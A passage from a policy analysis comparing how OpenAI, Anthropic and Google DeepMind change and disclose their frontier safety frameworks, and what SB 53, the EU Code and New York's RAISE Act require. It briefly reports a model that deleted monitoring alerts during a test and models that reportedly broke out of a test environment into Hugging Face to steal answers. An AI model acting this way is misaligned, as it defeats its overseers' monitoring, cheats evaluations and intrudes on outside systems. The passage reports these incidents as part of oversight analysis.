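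The appendix named in the disputed entry is even harder to reconcile with OpenAI's reading. It lists a lack of autonomy among the claims that could show OpenAI's safeguards against misalignment are sufficient, and tests of long-range autonomy as possible evidence. So under the framework, OpenAI could meet the requirement by arguing that a model was too limited to be dangerous, but it instead used that argument to say the requirement did not apply.

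At least one outsider had read the text the critics' way before the dispute began. In April 2025, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman described cyberattacks as the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. He made the remark in passing, but the dispute could not have influenced it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, quoted Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, who also thought the wording was clear. According to Gallagher, so did Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi.

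OpenAI may be right about what it meant, but it published the framework partly so that outsiders could hold it to its commitments, and they could rely only on the text.

### Whether the model was autonomous enough

OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact. It admitted in the system card that this would not be adequate for a report on safeguards against the risks of internal use. Its compliance therefore depended on its reading of the table and on the model's lack of long-range autonomy.

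A spokesperson told Nolan that indirect tests had not shown this ability and that internal experts, including the SAG, had confirmed the finding. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for the ability.

OpenAI rated the model High for cyberattacks because it could not rule that level out, but it treated long-range autonomy as absent because its tests had not demonstrated it. If it had treated the uncertainty about autonomy just as cautiously, it would have needed the safeguards even on its own reading of the policy.

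The evidence in the system card is mixed. In one simulated attack, the model set off alarms, found a key in a log, used it to enter the monitoring system and deleted the alerts. Getting around monitoring is the skill that the disputed safeguard is meant to contain, although testers had told the model to attack, so the result does not show that it would try to escape oversight without being told to. US government testers found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. But it solved none of the challenges when Irregular, a security company, tested it on multi-stage attacks.

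The question came up again in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Nolan (2026) wrote in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that the models had reportedly operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that this was clearly long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were.

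These were later and stronger models, so the incident does not prove that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex. But it suggests that models met OpenAI's narrower condition within about five months. By then, the company should have had the safeguards in place under either reading.

The incident also started a second dispute about wording. Calvin and Johnston thought the models appeared to have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, which would have triggered OpenAI's promise to halt development. A model can reach that level by producing working exploits for unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, which a break-in at one company does not establish. It can also reach that level by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal, which is closer to what happened. Johnston acknowledged that the wording left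 room for dispute.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. In August it wrote that it had assessed its previous models, including Sol, as High. On 1 September it described Astra as the first model it had designated Critical, so it evidently had not rated the unreleased model involved in the break-in Critical. OpenAI did not tell the public how it had applied the wording to that model.

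OpenAI does not appear to have published the clarification it promised in February, ten months ago. It could come with the rewrite of the framework reported in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Someone who reads only the framework will find the requirement without OpenAI's condition, which is in the system card of a model the company has since surpassed.

### New tests under an old policy

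In version 1.0, Anthropic tied its autonomy threshold to a 50% success rate on a list of tasks, so the strictness of the rule depended on the tasks. Suppose a model passes three of five tasks, or 60%, and crosses the threshold. If the company then replaces one of those three with a harder task that the model fails, the same model scores 40% and no longer needs the stronger protections, even though the 50% figure hasn't changed.

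Anthropic replaced the tasks in 2024 without first updating the policy, and that October it called the new ones a stronger test of the same benchmark. There is no evidence that the change made the threshold harder to reach. But Anthropic's disclosure did not name the new tasks or compare the model's results on the two sets, so outsiders must rely on the company's description.

Anthropic attributed the episode to "an ambiguity in the previous policy", but the policy was less ambiguous than this suggests. Version 1.0 gave "slightly modifying the set of evaluations" as an example of an update, and every update needed the board's approval and had to appear in the document first.

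Two arguments favour Anthropic, but neither is strong. The first is that it had labelled the tasks as placeholders, so readers knew they would change. But warning people that a list will change does not remove a promise about how to change it. The second is that Anthropic had explicitly required an update in one particular case, when it wrote new tests after a false alarm, so a reader could infer that other changes to the tests did not need one. But the false-alarm rule looks more like an application of the general procedure than a limit on it.

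Anthropic disclosed the change when it released version 2.0, which dropped the rule, so it was too late for the public to ask the company to follow it. But Anthropic volunteered the information, and outsiders would have struggled to discover the change themselves because the published policy still listed the old tasks.

The company also said it intended to "proactively clarify policy ambiguities". The footnote in version 2.1 falls slightly short of this, because it allows the company to act on its own reading first and clarify the text later.

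### Old test results for a new model

Google's case is about which model a set of test results covers. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for difficult problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google's framework called for evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

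The comparison may exaggerate the effect of the update, because Deep Think reasons for longer than the standard model. A puzzle score is also a poor measure of whether a model could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. But a score more than two and a half times as high looks like a material increase in performance, and new evaluations are meant to show whether the dangerous abilities have grown too.

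The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model, so the existing evaluations applied. After a follow-up question, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher inferred from this that the updated Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, users had access to an unannounced frontier model during that week. The inference is plausible but unproven, because it rests mainly on the timing and Gallagher reports no confirmation from Google.

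If Gallagher is right, Google's first answer was wrong about the most important fact, which model people were using. The second answer may still be true. Google may have run the tests its framework called for and not published them, which would be a failure of disclosure rather than testing. Outsiders could not tell whether Google had run them, because either way they would have seen an old report and a new product.

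Google can keep a product name like "Deep Think" while replacing the model behind it. It could prevent this kind of doubt by stating which model each product runs on and which model each evaluation tested.

OpenAI published its interpretation in a system card and Anthropic reported that it had changed its tests, but Google explained its position only after a watchdog asked.

Nine weeks after the Deep Think update, Google DeepMind relaxed the rule itself in version 3.1. The new wording makes reassessment depend partly on what the company expects to find, which would make Google's first answer easier to defend. It is not known whether the dispute influenced the revision.

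### Exceptions for emergencies and rivals

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written exceptions that would let them lower their protections in unusual circumstances. The table compares what each company would have to disclose.

| Exception | When it applies | What the company must disclose | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0: extreme emergency | For example, a rogue state is about to cause a global catastrophe with AI, and AI would help in the defence | The case for loosening, publicly "to the extent possible" | Consult governments |
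| Anthropic, version 2.1: unprotected rival | A rival has passed a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent protections, and poses a serious risk to the world | The overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own | Put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, version 2: unprotected rival | OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that a rival has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Publicly, that it is making the adjustment; also information to show that it remains more protective than the rival | Overall risk must not rise meaningfully, and OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival |

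OpenAI's exception has the clearest notice requirement, because the company must acknowledge that it has made the adjustment. Anthropic's exception concerning rivals required the company to acknowledge how dangerous AI was, but did not explicitly require it to say that it had lowered its protections, and did not specify an audience. A general statement about the risks of AI might have met the requirement.

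Anthropic attached both of its exceptions to its rules on changing the policy, so they most naturally read as requiring it to update the public text before lowering any commitment. Such an update would have given outsiders better notice than the exceptions alone. But Anthropic never explicitly stated this requirement, and the footnote on rivals could also be read as allowing it to act without amending the policy.

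OpenAI's exception is also harder to use. Anthropic could act on a forecast that a rival was about to cross a threshold, whereas OpenAI has to confirm that the rival already has such a system. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, which is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. But if a rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still meet this requirement, so the condition on overall risk has to be the main limit on loosening.

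None of the exceptions sets a deadline for disclosure. OpenAI could lower its safeguards in March, acknowledge it in June and arguably still meet the condition.

Anthropic does not appear to have invoked either exception. Its public log of policy developments covers the whole period in which the exceptions applied and records no use of them. The log is better evidence that Anthropic didn't use the rival exception than that it didn't use the emergency one, because Anthropic could keep some of its reasons for an emergency exception private. The February 2026 rewrite was not a use of the rival exception, which applied only to a particular rival at a particular threshold.

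It is less certain whether OpenAI has used its exception. If it did so properly, it should have acknowledged this publicly. The GPT-5.3-Codex system card contains no such acknowledgement, and OpenAI based its defence of that release on its reading of the framework and did not cite a rival's conduct. This does not rule out an adjustment for another model.

OpenAI may not need the exception to take rivals into account. A separate list of what the SAG should consider when judging whether safeguards are sufficient includes the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the danger that other companies' released models already pose. The SAG could therefore accept weaker safeguards partly because a dangerous rival model was already available, without treating the decision as an adjustment. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, which might reveal such a decision, but it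 may summarise or redact that reasoning.

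## What the law now requires when a policy changes

Since 1 January 2026, California has been able to penalise a large AI company for breaking its own published safety framework. The European Union and New York have adopted similar rules. The rules in all three places mostly cover whom a company must tell when it changes its framework, how soon, and whether it must explain the change. None of them includes a general ban on weakening a framework.

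### California's thirty days

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies in full to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it.

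The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets its capability thresholds and what would lead it to update the document. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must "clearly and conspicuously" publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 does not define "material". From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update three of the law's definitions, but "material" is not among them. The company is therefore the first to judge whether its own edit is material, and it may see the edit as smaller than an outsider would. For example, Anthropic called its May 2025 change on insiders "a minor revision", although the change considerably narrowed the security standard. A sensible test would be whether a change matters to someone who relied on the old text, and the insider change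 was material by that test.

The law also doesn't specify when the 30 days begin. They most naturally start on the day the company makes the modification, which could mean the day its board approves the new text or the day the text takes effect.

Only California's Attorney General can sue. The penalty depends on how serious the violation is, up to a maximum of $1 million per violation. A company can be penalized for failing to publish a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, or not following its framework. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The law does not specify whether a breach that lasts a month counts as one violation or many.

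Violations may be harder to find than to punish. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the Attorney General must rely on press reports, tips and suspicion. The tips could still be good, because SB 53 protects employees who manage these risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General, and they could know about an unpublished change that no outside reader could detect.

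### What the European AI Office receives

The EU's rules on policy changes are in a voluntary code of practice that helps companies comply with the AI Act. Companies may show compliance in other ways, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed the code.

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to add a changelog to their frameworks for "any update", giving the version number, the date, and how and why the text changed. This is stricter than California's rule because it has no exception for immaterial edits and requires a description of the change as well as a reason for it.

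The signatory must give the EU's AI Office unredacted access to the update within five business days of the update being "confirmed", which the Code defines as having received the approvals that the company's own procedures require. If final approval comes from a company's board and the board gives it on a Monday, the AI Office must have access to the text by the following Monday, barring holidays. This definition leaves less room to dispute when the deadline period starts than California's rule does.

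Signatories promise the public much less. They have to publish only a summary of their framework and updates, with sensitive material removed, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. A signatory could therefore document a change fully for regulators in Brussels but leave it out of the public summary.

The Code also limits loosening in a way that California's law does not. A signatory must keep its framework "at least state-of-the-art", which the Code defines as going beyond accepted best practice. A company that fully documented a loosening could still breach the Code if the new text fell below that standard. The effect of this limit depends on how strictly the AI Office applies a broad phrase, and outsiders may never see the texts it compares.

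The underlying duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can now demand information, seek access to models and order recalls. The AI Act also allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

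### New York and the threat of a federal override

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is final but does not apply until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The main duty on large developers, as the law firm Davis Polk summarises it, is to "implement, publish, and adhere to" a framework.

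The rewrite replaced much of New York's original text with California's wording, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), so New York's rule on modified frameworks is probably close to California's 30-day rule. But *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a legal alert, describes some of the remaining provisions as "a marked departure" from California's.

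New York differs in having a regulator that can add detail. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make and enforce rules under the Act. If that power extends to framework changes, the department could specify which changes are material and what a justification must contain.

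The amendments to New York's RAISE Act cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A company that repeatedly failed to publish its policy changes would still risk a larger penalty in New York than in California.

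Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports.

The federal government began trying to replace such state laws before New York finished its own. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws. Gallagher notes that its recommendations included no federal requirement for safety frameworks.

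By October, Congress had at least two proposals to consider, the FRONTIER Act from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan and a leaked draft that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make it legally harder than it is today to prevent a dangerous release. Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. In a separate policy proposal, Anthropic had argued that Congress should leave state law alone unless it enacts a rigorous federal regime.

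No federal statute appears to have displaced the state laws by early December 2026. On 10 November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) still treated SB 53 as a law that California was putting into practice, and listed the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices the state had to make. The legal position could change quickly, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress overrode SB 53 without replacing it, the duty to publish changes would disappear, and outsiders would again depend on what each company had promised.

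### The legal duties beside the promises

The table compares the legal rules with the companies' promises on notice. The entries for New York's deadline and reasons are inferences, based on the text that New York's law borrows from California's.

| Rule | Changes covered | Deadline | Reasons required? | Who sees the change | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, RSP 3.4 | All | On or before the effective date | No | Public | None |
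| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | No promise | None | No | No promise | None |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | "Substantive" ones, until the promise was dropped in 2025 | None | No | Public, "as appropriate" | None |
| California, SB 53 | Material | Within 30 days | Yes | Public, with redactions | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Probably material | Probably within 30 days | Probably | Public | $1 million, then $3 million |
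| EU Code of Practice | All | Five business days after approval | Yes | AI Office; public summary if necessary | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act |

Almost any legal duty is an advance for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, since neither company promises in its current framework to tell the public when the framework changes. The duty to give reasons for a change is new for all three companies.

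California gives companies more time to publish a policy change than Anthropic promised to take. Suppose a company's board approves a weaker testing rule on Monday 1 March 2027 and staff apply it the same day. The company releases a model on 19 March and publishes the new rule on 31 March. It would have met California's deadline, even though the public still had only the old rule when the model came out. The AI Office would have had the new text by 8 March. Anthropic's own clause would have required the company to publish it by 1 March.

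SB 53 has a partial safeguard against this. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments under its framework and of other steps it took to comply. The developer could hardly describe a test it had skipped without misleading readers. But an accurate summary can still omit that the underlying rule changed 18 days earlier.

California's SB 53 is also looser than Anthropic's policy about what a company has to explain. The policy promises a record of the differences between versions, whereas the law requires a justification, which can leave changes out. A company could publish a rewritten framework and argue that it needs more flexibility without listing the duties it had removed. The law doesn't require a redline or an archive of old versions, so a reader might have nothing to compare the new text with.

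California's law may already have led Google DeepMind to weaken a promise. In April 2026 the company replaced its commitment to update its framework every year with one to review it every year, which is closer to the law's requirement to "review and, as appropriate, update". A company that aligns its policy with the law has little reason to keep a promise that goes further, though Google DeepMind may have had other reasons for the change.

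SB 53 penalises a large developer for not following its own framework, so a company can bind itself to a stricter notice rule than the statute's by putting it in that framework. If Anthropic's promise to publish changes by their effective date were in its legal framework, publishing a day late could be a violation, even with 29 days of the statutory period left. But the promise is in the RSP, and Anthropic uses a different document to comply with the law.

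### One company, two documents

On 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework. The company said it would use this document to comply with SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while the RSP would remain voluntary. Anthropic can therefore change the RSP without having to publish a justification under California law.

Anthropic's own statements gave readers some reason to expect otherwise. When it endorsed the bill, it said the requirements would formalise existing practices and gave its RSP as an example. In December it added that the law ensured that commitments like these "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later, it removed the pause commitment from the RSP. It did so openly, but probably not because the law required it to.

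Gallagher, writing for The Midas Project, calls the result a "dual-track system" in which the voluntary policy contains the detailed commitments and the enforceable compliance framework is vague. She describes the framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding protections attached to them, and warns that other companies will copy the approach. She argues that an auditor who checked Anthropic against the framework would probably find that the company had complied, because the document was designed to be easy to satisfy.

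Anthropic's stated reason is that the two documents serve different purposes. The RSP sets out what the company considers best practice, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law. In the current RSP, Anthropic adds that it wants to keep the policy focused on the risks it prioritises most, and that it defines "catastrophic risk" differently from SB 53. In the RSP, the term means harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

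This explanation is partly convincing, because the compliance framework covers cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological threats, for which the RSP has no thresholds of its own, so it isn't simply a shorter copy. But the different coverage only explains why Anthropic wrote an additional document, not why the RSP's firm commitments could not also appear in the enforceable one. Whatever Anthropic's reasons were, SB 53 creates a likely motive for leaving them out, since a company can be fined for missing an ambitious promise in its legal framework but not for missing the same promise made elsewhere.

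The Attorney General might argue that the RSP is covered anyway. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which the RSP fits fairly well. Anthropic could answer that the law requires one framework covering ten subjects, that it has published one, and that a voluntary policy with a different definition of catastrophe does not count as another. No public ruling appears to have settled the question. Anthropic's answer seems stronger, because otherwise every internal safety protocol could count as a framework.

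The law also bars a frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear, and this covers statements about the RSP. If Anthropic publicly claimed to follow an RSP commitment that it had secretly stopped following, it could be liable, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. However, the law does not require Anthropic to give notice when it openly changes this voluntary policy.

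It is less clear which OpenAI document the laws cover. Its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 is the most likely one for both California and Europe, but California's SB 53 had already applied for almost five months by then. When The Midas Project accused OpenAI in February of violating SB 53, it based the accusation on the Preparedness Framework. In its defence, OpenAI argued about what that framework's wording meant, which suggests, but does not prove, that it accepted that the law covered the framework at the time.

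The answer will matter when OpenAI publishes the rewrite it promised in August. If the Preparedness Framework is still its legal framework, or if the newer document incorporates it, OpenAI will have to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change. If the two documents are legally separate, it may not have to.

Google has not made the division as explicit as Anthropic has, and it is unclear which document the company relies on in California. In Europe, it appears to rely on the Frontier Safety Framework. Version 3.1's grounds for an early review closely follow the Code, and that version was the first to include a changelog. The previous version had no changelog, although it came out seven weeks after the EU duties began. That is not evidence of a breach, because the AI Office may have received a fuller copy than the public did.

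### Version 2.1 under California's rule

Anthropic's RSP version 2.1, which dropped the promise to define ASL-4 tests before training an ASL-3 model, is a useful test case for SB 53. Suppose the law had been in force in March 2025 and had covered the RSP.

The change would very likely have been material, because SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company defines and assesses its thresholds, which is what the promise concerned. Anthropic might have disagreed, since its policy page called the revision "minor updates". Counting from the effective date of 31 March, Anthropic would have had until 30 April to publish all of version 2.1 and a justification. That deadline would have fallen 22 days before it released Claude Opus 4.

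Anthropic appears to have published the text on the day it took effect, and the changelog inside it gave a reason for dropping the promise. It would therefore have met the deadline with a month to spare, and the law would not have made it publish sooner or say much more.

The law might have improved how Anthropic presented the change, because the duty to publish "clearly and conspicuously" applies to the justification as well as to the framework. Anthropic gave its explanation only in the changelog, not on the web page that announced the revision. The law does not say where a justification must appear, so an Attorney General could have accepted the changelog or could have called it inconspicuous and asked for a sentence on the page saying which promise Anthropic had removed.

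Version 2.1 also dropped a promise about updating the thresholds at the autonomy checkpoint. The rule would have made more difference here, because Anthropic did not record the removal anywhere. If the change was material, failing to publish a justification would have violated the rule. The EU Code would more reliably have required a record, since its changelog must describe how the text changed and so should include every deleted duty, though Anthropic might have shared that description only with the AI Office.

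Neither set of rules would have obliged Anthropic to keep the ASL-4 promise. Under SB 53, Anthropic could have faced a penalty of up to $1 million for missing the promise, but it could have avoided this by deleting the promise in time and explaining why. A company that expects to miss a commitment therefore has a legal reason to amend its framework first.
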